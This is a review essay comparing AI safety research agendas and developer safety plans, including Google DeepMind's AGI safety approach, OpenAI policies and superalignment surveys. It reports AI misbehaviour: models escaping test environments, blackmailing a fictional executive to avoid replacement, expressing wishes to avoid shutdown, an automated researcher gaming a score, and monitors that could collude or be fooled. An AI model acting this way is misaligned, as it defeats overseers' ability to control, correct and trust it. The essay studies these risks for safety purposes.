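The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on the 2024 challenge paper among other sources. A committee of eight academics prepared a draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it in Singapore on April 26, 2025, and the writers revised it in several rounds. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, government officials, and people from nonprofits.

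The document divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also identifies work that competitors could share with little harm to their own interests, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. It describes research directions more broadly than the 2024 paper does, so it is more useful to a ministry deciding what to fund, though a student looking for a topic would do better with the 2024 paper.

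A second meeting in May 2026 had participants from 13 countries. Its steering committee had 14 members, including one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and one from a Singapore government agency. They made societal resilience a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

### Whether many authors make a balanced list

A long author list should make a paper more balanced, since each person can object when something important is missing. Without such objections, a paper can leave out an important problem, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of its five problems with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", which is not among the five problems.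 The test driver was looking at a phone, and managers who could have checked on drivers rarely did. The crash also looks like a failure of safe exploration, which is among the five, because Uber was collecting data on public roads with a system it expected to make mistakes.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that such lists focus too much on what the developer controls and too little on power and the people a system affects. The 2024 paper is better in this respect because it covers jobs, corporate power and liability. Its authors include an economist, Anton Korinek, and a law professor, Lilian Edwards.

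Having more authors helps less with a gap that they all share. Of the 42 authors, 41 gave affiliations in Europe or North America, and one was at Peking University. Question 160 is about how well language models represent the global south, but no author gave an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. None worked at a leading AI company either, which kept company priorities out of the list of questions but also left the paper without an author inside a company that trains the largest models.

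The number of names is also a poor guide to who made the decisions. On the 2024 paper, 16 of the 42 authors had an advisory role. In Singapore, the committee wrote the draft and the participants responded to it. Participants could ask for changes to a paragraph, but they probably found it harder to change which subjects the draft covered.

Both Singapore editions exclude research on AI policy from their scope. This is their most important omission, and it makes their list narrower than that of the 2024 paper, which had a smaller group of authors but devotes a whole chapter to policy. According to the 2026 edition's executive summary, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. How to create those incentives is a policy question, so the research priorities do not cover it.

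Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share contributors. Nicholas Carlini and Dan Hendrycks, who worked on the 2021 list, gave feedback on the 2024 paper. Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Stephen Casper and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took part in both the 2024 paper and the first Singapore document. Steinhardt, who had worked on the 2016 and 2021 lists, was also in Singapore.

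## Technical safety plans published by AI developers

No one from the leading AI companies co-wrote the 2024 challenge paper, but these companies publish their own technical safety plans. Each plan reviews research selectively to justify what the company intends to do.

The fullest example is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which explains in more than 100 pages how the company means to build AGI without severe harm. Its 30 authors include Tom Everitt, who led the 2018 survey of AGI safety. The paper focuses on the research they considered most important for a leading AI company to invest in, rather than covering the whole field. They gave priority to areas that already had empirical support or seemed necessary for reducing risk. They mention the theory of ideal agents, which was prominent in Everitt's survey, as a long-term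 bet that is also worth funding. This suggests that Google DeepMind does not expect to rely on the theory soon, but it is not evidence that the theory is wrong.

### Severe harm and early action

Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Extinction clearly qualifies, but a fatal self-driving car crash doesn't, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide where the threshold lies between these extremes.

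For most risks they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them. They say rules that come too early can do more harm than good, and point out that airline deregulation brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. But severe harms must be prevented before they happen. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

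This is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. The plan's compromise is to act on risks from abilities that researchers can already foresee and to defer others, such as an AI that edits its own internal numbers, until there is more evidence. This works only if new abilities come with some warning, which is one of the plan's five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it implies for the plan |
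|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach, which relies on more computing power, more data and better algorithms | Choose safeguards that fit today's training methods |
| AI can surpass the most capable people | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that the company could introduce at short notice |
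| AI may speed up AI research | Let AI do more of the safety research too |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly unless computing power and research effort do | Test the approach on each generation of models and plan only a few generations ahead |

The assumption that the current approach to AI will continue could fail in two ways. If progress slowed drastically, much of the planned research would become irrelevant, but the danger would also shrink. If a new kind of AI replaced today's, the company would have to fundamentally reconsider the plan. Shah and colleagues think such a replacement is unlikely in the near future because no other approach looks as promising.

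The need for safeguards at short notice also explains much of what the plan leaves out, such as lines of research that might eventually give firmer guarantees but may not be ready in time.

### Four risk areas

Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by their source, while Google DeepMind's plan groups them by the kind of remedy they need. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend, for example by giving a convincing answer that it knows is false. A mistake is harm the AI did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organizations and AI systems interacting, so changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

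This grouping splits up some familiar topics, such as loss of control. The first international report treats it as one subject, but the plan classifies it as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI loose, as misalignment if the AI escapes against everyone's wishes, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over their decisions to AI.

The plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because no adversary is trying to defeat the precautions, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well as it does for human error. They name two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something dangerous without realizing it, and armies might use unreliable AI because they fear falling behind. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, later flagged the industry's move into military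 work as an emerging risk.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a company cannot create. They call these risks a much bigger category, so they did not exclude them as unimportant. Leaving them out is sensible in one company's plan but would be a serious gap in a survey of AI risk.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from misusers

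The approach to misuse starts by assessing whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Staff describe plausible attacks, identify the abilities attackers would need from the model, and set a threshold for each ability. They then test the model on substitute tasks, because it would be unethical to test directly whether a beginner could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The substitutes include multiple-choice questions, practical tasks for agents, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task.

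A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it. One team improved a model's performance on a hacking benchmark up to 20-fold, using methods such as giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. It is unclear how much effort is enough, because testers can always find further improvements. Developers also can't test constantly, so they set a lower score as an early warning.

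If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits the riskiest functions to approved customers and protects the model from theft. The developer can also help defenders, for instance by finding and repairing weaknesses in a power company's software before attackers use them. The plan combines these measures because none is reliable alone. For example, the problem of making image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation remains largely unsolved after more than 9,000 papers.

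A separate team then tries to defeat the safeguards. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

### Training a model and guarding against it

The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment: training the model to have the intended goals, and limiting the damage if that training fails.

Training requires people to judge work that they may not fully understand. Shah and colleagues use the term amplified oversight for what other researchers call scalable oversight. They want feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. One method is debate. If an AI has drafted a contract several thousand pages long, a second AI can point to a flaw in a few lines, and a lawyer can quickly check those lines.

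The debate experiments they review had mixed results. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, training models to debate copies of themselves improved accuracy by about 4%. Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many smaller claims so that only one is wrong and neither side knows which. The honest debater then can't show the judge where the error is.

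Even perfect feedback covers only the situations that come up in training, so developers look for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those too.

To limit the damage from a misaligned model, the company treats it like an employee who may be disloyal. The model gets only the access it needs, and other systems record and check what it does. A monitor that uses little compute can screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. Shah and colleagues warn that using the monitor's findings to train the model may teach it to hide bad behavior rather than avoid it.

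Containment cannot fully replace good training, because the plan expects AI systems to eventually help align their successors. A misaligned model might do subtly bad research, which is much harder to detect than an attempt to break into a server.

Their greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model secretly pursues a harmful long-term goal. They think models will very likely learn to plan, and find that flawed rewards are already common. They are least sure whether training will produce harmful long-term goals, and put the chance anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

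### What the model knew

The plan's definition of misalignment depends on what an AI knows. More precisely, Shah and colleagues call a harmful output misaligned if it has "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The AI need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that researchers could detect it with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal signals. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the joke counts as a mistake, not misalignment.

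Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free disk space. The agent deletes a folder called "old", which held the only copy of last year's invoices. It had seen that someone opened the folder that morning, but it wrote in its reasoning that the folder looked unused. Researchers train a probe and find an internal signal that the folder was in use.

If the agent had learned to ignore such signals because training rewarded it for finishing quickly, the deletion was misaligned. If instead the signal had no influence and the agent treated anything named "old" as rubbish, most people would call the deletion a mistake. The definition seems to make this misalignment too, because the habit is also inside the model and the designers would not endorse it. Many ordinary errors would then count as misalignment. Shah and colleagues themselves class it as a mistake when an AI takes a sarcastic suggestion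 to put glue on pizza seriously, although the text it read may have contained enough clues to the sarcasm.

The broad definition suits the plan because it classes doubtful cases as misalignment, which the plan covers, rather than as mistakes, which it doesn't. The definition would be less useful for counting incidents, since two companies could classify the same deletion differently. To agree, they would need to know which signals affected the model's decision. Interpretability research might reveal this, but Shah and colleagues describe it as "still quite nascent". Some remedies work whether the cause is misalignment or a mistake. For example, the plan suggests training models to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, which would have prevented the deletion of the invoices.

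### Safety cases for AGI

A developer eventually has to make a safety case, an argument that a particular model is safe enough to use. The plan describes four kinds of safety case for misalignment.

| Basis | Argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried | It may hide its abilities during tests |
| Control | Monitors would notice harmful actions in time to prevent the harm | An AI monitor may cooperate with the AI it is watching |
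| Incentives | Training gave the AI no reason to pursue harmful goals | Training may not cover enough of the situations it will meet |
| Understanding | The AI's internal workings show that it will act safely | Interpretability is far from supporting such a claim |

Only the inability and control arguments are practical now. In 2025 Shah and colleagues considered inability the right argument for existing models but expected that it might soon stop applying. For hacking, it stopped applying at OpenAI the following year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that with the right tools and access its Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A developer can't plausibly argue that such a model is unable to do serious damage, so it has to base its argument on safeguards.

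A control argument depends on how the monitors fail. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the full 10% if they have the same blind spots. An AI monitor that shares the goals of the model it watches could deliberately let everything through. One remedy is to have a weaker but more trustworthy model watch the stronger one. The company can test this arrangement by having a team of people control the untrusted model and try to get harmful actions past the monitors.

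OpenAI has since proposed similar arguments for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any advanced reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes AI more complex in ways that are hard to assess with the rigor applied to aircraft.

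### Plans, agendas and policies

Shah and colleagues consider their plan closest to one that Anthropic published in 2023, but they put more emphasis on monitoring, security and training for unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's 2022 approach focused on building AI that could do alignment research. Google DeepMind also wants to automate this research, but as a way to speed up the work rather than as its main aim.

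Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists problems for outside researchers to work on, including measuring models' abilities and alignment, controlling models that may be misaligned, and overseeing work that people can't easily check. It does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards.

OpenAI's main documents are policy statements. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. The company will not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that policy to the legal requirements of California and the European Union.

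OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains research models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of models try to get out.

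| Document | Kind |
|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Selective literature review and research agenda |
| Anthropic's recommended directions | Research agenda |
| *Preparedness Framework* | Statement of policy |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Statement of policy |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* | Statement of policy |

A policy gives outsiders something definite to check, such as whether a company trains its models without live internet access. A literature review is more useful for understanding why the company expects a safeguard to work.

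### Can a company review its own plan?

A company that sells AI has an interest in concluding that it can build AI safely. Shah and colleagues partly address this by recommending that people who did not design the safeguards test them, either a separate internal team or outside partners. Such testing can expose a bad safeguard, but the company still chooses the assumptions and decides which risks are out of scope. OpenAI also keeps the final decision inside the company. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

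Outsiders provide some checks on developers. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade in 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with various outside testers. But Anthropic's lead rested partly on its transparency, which doesn't show that a safety plan works. Courts may examine failures more closely. On the day OpenAI published its November document, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments.

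### Reliance on gradual progress

The plan could fail if abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. Shah and colleagues reply that they assume progress is gradual only relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. This makes the assumption more plausible but less reassuring. If a company needs two years to assemble the resources for the next generation of models, it has two years to prepare. If AI researchers cut that to two months, progress is just as gradual by the plan's measure, but the company has only two months to prepare.

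They answer that AI will also speed up safety research, probably at a similar rate at first, because both kinds of research involve tasks such as running experiments. They admit that the longer term is hard to predict. Warnings can be short, as with the Astra model. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, the company announced that the model had reached it. The tests gave a warning, as the plan assumes, but there was little time to develop new safeguards.

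### Governance and the developer's own intentions

Shah and colleagues concede that technical work is "only half of the picture" and that governance may matter more. If one company blocks a dangerous use and its competitor doesn't, attackers will go to the competitor. They hope their plan will help the industry agree on standards. OpenAI's leaders later went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), proposing a starting point for shared safety standards and supporting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

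*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AGI that reliably does what people want would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, including people with malicious aims. It concludes that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It recommends control methods and robustness, both of which Google DeepMind's plan includes, but particularly emphasizes good governance.

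The plan's four areas, as defined, do not cover harm from a developer deliberately using its own AI to seize power. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm against the developer's intent, a mistake is harm the AI did not foresee, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive. Critch and Russell's scheme covers this case because one of its criteria is whether an AI's creators intended harm.

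### Revision and practice

Shah and colleagues called their approach exploratory and expected it to change. The company carries out the part of the plan on misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist their operators' control. It is harder to tell whether the company has followed the rest of the plan, because there it committed to directions for research rather than dated steps.

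OpenAI's changes are easier to trace because they followed specific incidents. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models gained access to outside systems during a test of its hacking ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company then paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

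These incidents support Google DeepMind's decision to combine several defenses. Isolation failed in September, but monitors detected the model. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI no longer considers isolation sufficient on its own. The incidents are weaker evidence that monitoring is reliable, since OpenAI could report only the escapes that somebody noticed.

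## What the surveys say about AI more capable than humans

Monitoring works only if somebody can recognize a harmful action, which is harder when an AI system is more capable than the people checking its work. Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms people, but writers differ on how many tasks this must include. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for years without causing control problems. The surveys' discussions of superhuman AI are mostly about systems that outperform people at a wide range of tasks, or about superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly everything.

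*The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system's performance on a task T, written A(T), with human performance, H(T). An artificial general intelligence has A(T) = H(T) for every task, and a superintelligence has A(T) ≫ H(T) for every task. Real systems don't fit this scheme, because they are ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) borrows a more useful distinction from OpenAI, between general superhuman models, which are only somewhat ahead of people and which people can still supervise imperfectly, and superintelligence, which comes later.

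AI systems more capable than humans are hard to survey because people cannot reliably judge their work and there is little direct evidence about them. The first problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. If an AI designs a protein, a laboratory can test whether it folds as predicted, even if no biologist understands the design. But if an AI recommends a pension reform that will take 30 years to show its effects, ministers have to judge its reasoning, which they may not be able to follow.

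### Where superhuman AI appears

*AI Alignment*, by a Peking University team, uses superhuman AI mainly to explain why alignment matters. It traces the largest risks to four conditions: people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals, those goals conflict with what people want, and people lose control of their future as a result. It calls the likelihoods of these conditions non-trivial but does not estimate them. It cites a poll in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, but warns that such answers may depend on the wording of the question.

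Shen and colleagues separate established risks, such as biased or invented answers, from risks they anticipate in more advanced models, such as awareness of being tested, deception, resistance to shutdown and power-seeking. They report that models existing in 2023, given carefully designed questions, already expressed a desire to avoid shutdown, and that larger models expressed it more strongly. This was weak evidence that resistance to shutdown had become an established risk, because a model that expresses this desire has not tried to act on it.

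Shah and colleagues explicitly limit their plan to AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave goal drift and new risks from superintelligence to future work. The plan still covers very capable AI, because hardly anyone is in the top 1% at many things. If skill in law, chemistry and programming were independent, only one in a million people trained in all three would be in the top 1% of each. Shah and colleagues add that AI with merely human abilities, running at much greater speed and scale, could produce results beyond what people achieve. Their plan therefore has to deal with AI that its supervisors cannot fully check, even though the plan stops short of superintelligence.

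Surveys of training methods cover superhuman AI more briefly. The alignment chapter of *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers prompting, training on good examples and RLHF, and discusses superhuman AI at the end, under limitations and future directions. A survey limited to training on people's preferences could leave it out, because it can compare methods of learning from people's choices without assessing whether those choices are right.

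The contents pages of two surveys give a rough measure of how much of each survey is about AI more capable than humans. The broad count below includes every section whose heading names scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, deceptive alignment or the risks of more advanced models. The narrow count includes only sections whose headings name weak-to-strong generalization or the risks of more advanced models. A section's length is the number of pages from its first page to the first page of the next section, and a survey's total length runs from the introduction to the last page before the references.

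| Survey | Total pages | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment*, February 2024 version | 57 | 7 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 46 | 7 (15%) | 1 (2%) |

The broad count is probably too high, because scalable oversight also helps with tasks that are merely laborious to judge, such as summarizing a long book. The narrow count misses passages in introductions and elsewhere. The results also depend a good deal on which headings are counted. Adding the four pages that Shen and colleagues devote to inner alignment, which was still largely theoretical, would raise their share to 24%.

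### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Most of those pages describe ways to extend human judgment. The Peking University team describes one called iterated distillation and amplification. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant, and together they can do more than the person or the assistant could alone (amplification). Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole group (distillation), and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant. The method assumes that errors do not build up. If each round preserved 98% of what the person wanted, 20 rounds would preserve only about 67%.

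Shen and colleagues also cover debate between two AI systems and task decomposition, in which people judge small parts of a job they could not judge as a whole. Supporters of debate claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kim and colleagues review later experiments that partly support this claim. In one, weak models judged stronger ones more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Judges did better still when they could read the source article themselves, but such an article may not exist when the AI's knowledge goes beyond any written source.

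Another technique, sandwiching, tests oversight on current systems. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work from the model, and the experts grade the result. In one example from Kim and colleagues, non-experts scored 66.0 alone, the model scored 65.6, and the two together scored 78.0. This is encouraging, but the test requires experts who know the right answers, and there would be no such experts for a system better than all of them.

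Weak-to-strong generalization approaches the problem from the other side, by asking how much a capable model can learn from a poor teacher. OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a model at the level of GPT-2 label examples and trained GPT-4 on the labels, errors included. The small model stood in for people and GPT-4 for a superhuman system. On language tasks, the trained model usually performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it had learned more than its teacher knew. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

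PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7.

The early follow-up studies were small. According to Kim and colleagues, many used simple tasks with two possible answers, and one that combined several weak teachers used models as small as GPT-2. More worryingly, they also describe a strong student that behaved well on matters its teacher understood but badly on others, a problem that a good average score could hide.

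AI models have since done some of the research on the method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week improving earlier methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. However, it brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Anthropic suggests this trial may have been too limited, since it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

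All these scores depend on an answer key, because nobody can calculate the ceiling without one. Developers supervising a superhuman model would not have the key, so they could use the method but not measure how well it worked.

### Surveys of superalignment

OpenAI introduced the word "superalignment" in 2023 for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. According to the Peking University team, OpenAI proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then using vast computing power to align more capable systems step by step. People would then have to align only the first system themselves. Papers devoted to superalignment began to appear in 2024, and they define it in different ways.

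Kim and colleagues take their definition from an explainer on IBM's website: "the process of supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence systems". They add the aim of making such systems more capable, so research that did nothing for safety could still count as progress. They also require, for scalable oversight, that

E[Align(B(A, X, S), O)] ≥ τ.

Here B is the behavior of system A on an input X, given supervision S. Align measures how well that behavior fits the objective O, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. The average is a poor choice for dangerous systems, because a model that scored 1 on 999 requests and 0 on the thousandth would pass with τ = 0.99, even if its one failure was helping someone make a biological weapon. The formula also defines A as a narrow AI system, which fits the survey's experiments but not its title.

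*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem as learning from unreliable labels when tasks are too complex for experts and the model is stronger than they are. Ordinary training assumes the labels are correct. Machine-learning researchers can start working on the problem as defined here, since they have long studied learning from noisy data. But people's mistakes may not be random. If every reviewer finds the same kind of false argument convincing, collecting more reviews will not help, and the model may learn to produce such arguments.

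Huang and colleagues propose a loop of three models. An attacker looks for requests that a learner handles badly, a critic explains what was wrong, and the learner improves, while people check a small share of cases. They admit that this would be very difficult to run in general but consider it feasible for mathematics and code. They also review evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output become less varied, and that fresh data can slow this decline but not stop it. The three models may be versions of one model, in which case the critic could miss the same mistakes the learner makes.

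*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) moves further from OpenAI's meaning. It argues that humans cannot feasibly supervise superintelligence directly, and proposes that people and AI align with each other through external oversight and motives within the AI.

These three works disagree even about how the methods relate. Kim and colleagues treat weak-to-strong generalization as a kind of scalable oversight, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* presents them as two separate approaches. Kim and colleagues review other people's experiments, while the other two papers mainly offer definitions and proposals. Their review is therefore the place to start for a reader who wants to know what has worked, and the limits of each experiment matter as much as the results.

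### The case for covering hypothetical risks

The argument for including risks that nobody has observed starts from the premise that AI may surpass people at most tasks. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would stop current methods at the human level, and note that AlphaFold already has a better intuitive grasp of proteins than any person. The events of 2026 have strengthened this premise more than any other. In November, for example, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as VentureBeat reported. In a revised version of their survey, Kim and colleagues call superintelligence "far from current AI capabilities". That may still be true of a system that is better than people at everything, but it is no longer a good reason to put off the subject.

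The second premise is that current training methods will fail on such systems because people cannot give them reliable feedback. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Feedback does not always depend on human judgment, since software can check a formal proof that no mathematician has yet understood. But most work cannot be checked this way, and AI systems can game even an objective score. In Anthropic's experiment, one of the automated researchers noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. People caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic warns that later systems could produce an "alien science" that people find much harder to verify.

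Third, some harm might be impossible to undo, so developers need a method before they have to use it, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argued. Nothing that happened in 2026 settles this. OpenAI detected some of its models' escapes from test environments and changed its safeguards afterward, which shows that people can correct some failures, but not that they could correct a failure by a system much better at hiding than they are.

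The last premise, that research on today's models will apply to later ones, is the weakest. Anthropic's best method did not clearly carry over from a small model to an existing large one. The early AGI surveys give another reason for doubt, because they covered theories of ideal agents at length and developers of language models have made little use of those theories.

### The case for keeping to observed risks

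The opposing argument starts from the premises that a survey's purpose is to assess evidence and that there is no evidence about superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents this as an old problem in the theory of knowledge, "Can we know the ways of the omniscient?", and finds religious undertones in talk of all-knowing beings and immortality. The question about knowledge is fair, though the resemblance to religion does not make the predictions false.

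The premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because several of the behaviors that Shen and colleagues listed as anticipated have since appeared in experiments. Models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and some blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. These models are not superintelligent, so their behavior is only indirect evidence about systems that would be, but a survey can still assess it as it would other evidence.

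Another premise is that discussing hypothetical risks takes attention away from what *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* calls the "small" problems of actual AI. This could well be true of research funding or a regulator's time, but it is a less convincing reason to leave the subject out of a survey, because two long surveys have only seven pages each on it by the broad count.

The argument also depends on surveys being able to add a risk once evidence for it appears. This works well for slow-moving risks. But a journal accepted the Peking University survey almost two years after the first preprint, whereas OpenAI first warned about its Astra model's hacking ability only two weeks before announcing that the model had reached the Critical level. A survey that added a risk only after such an announcement would reach readers too late to help them prepare.

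The case for including AI more capable than humans is therefore stronger than the case for leaving it out, provided that writers distinguish what researchers have observed in deployed systems, what they have produced in experiments with stand-ins for more capable AI, and what rests on argument alone. Writers can also choose among hypothetical topics by favoring problems that are ready for research, as Anwar and colleagues do. Weak-to-strong generalization is ready even though superintelligence does not exist, because researchers can run the experiments on small models that anyone can download.

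## How the surveys' definitions and research communities differ

Surveys that disagree about whether to cover superhuman AI often also disagree about what alignment is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue that any definition has to specify what people are trying to align and what they are trying to align it to. For example, a video recommender that keeps people watching by making them angry about politics may be doing exactly what its designers wanted. Two people who agree on every fact about it will still disagree about whether it is aligned if one compares the software with its designers' wishes and the other compares its effects on society with a standard of good public life.

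Jha and colleagues find three ideals behind the word.

| Ideal | What people try to align | To what | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behavior they can measure on a task | The developer's intentions | Its output falls short of the most competent output |
| Social judiciousness | Deployed systems in realistic settings | An outside moral or social standard | It creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable trends in society |
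| Takeover avoidance | What a future AGI or superintelligence optimizes for | Targets that do not involve taking over | It optimizes for undesirable effects in the world |

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on AI takeover. Most people who train chatbots now use it to mean something closer to task reliability.

### Can progress on one ideal hinder another?

The main example of disagreement between the research communities is hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Researchers who worry about misinformation want models to hallucinate less, but those who worry about takeover may object because a model that hallucinates less is also more competent. If it understands its own situation better, it may be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers with this concern would want developers to add specific countermeasures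 before reducing hallucination.

Task reliability can conflict with the other ideals too. A model trained to score higher in mathematics may also hallucinate more, as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did in 2025. Training a model to keep offensive remarks out of its written reasoning pleases users but may teach it to hide what it intends.

These conflicts are plausible, but the one about hallucination is still hypothetical. Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how often reducing hallucination also improves the abilities a scheming model would need. The answer may depend on the method. Teaching a model to admit it doesn't know a court case seems less risky than giving it detailed knowledge of how its developers test it.

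One of the three alternative views they answer is that the disagreements are purely about values, or that a single broad concept covers all of them. They reply that no single ideal can unify aims when an intervention promotes one and damages another. This is too strong, because health is a single ideal even though a drug may help the heart and harm the liver. They also argue that the disagreement is partly factual: almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers with other priorities must find it implausible. But a researcher might think a takeover quite likely and still study racial bias, because that is what they know how to do.

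A more modest objection is that the ideals seldom conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several ideals at once. Outside testing can too, but only if the testers know what to look for. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals, so an official worried about racial bias could end up ordering a test of whether a model can copy itself. Jha and colleagues say they have found no published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary, but they haven't counted the conflicts either, so it is unclear how common they are.

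The last objection is that such claims need data on what researchers do. The reply is that researchers must separate the concepts before measuring anything. This is reasonable, since a count of papers containing the word "alignment" would mix all three concepts.

### The definitions side by side

The last column of this table gives the ideal each definition seems closest to. Most of the surveys predate these three ideals, so the match is approximate.

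| Survey | Term | What has to meet the standard | The standard | Closest ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | AGI safety | Nearly all future AGIs | Very basic human values | Takeover avoidance |
| Ashmore and colleagues | Assurance | A learned component, throughout its life | Safe enough for its intended use | Task reliability |
| McKinlay and colleagues | Value alignment | A continuing process between people and machines | The values of different groups | Social judiciousness |
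| Peking University team | Alignment | The behavior of AI systems | Human intentions and values | All three |
| Shen and colleagues | Alignment | The objectives designers set and those the AI acquires | Human values | Takeover avoidance, in part |
| Sun and colleagues | Trustworthiness | A language model | Eight dimensions, such as truthfulness | Task reliability and social judiciousness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Catastrophic risk | People, organizations and AI systems | No devastating harm to vast numbers of people | Takeover avoidance, in part |
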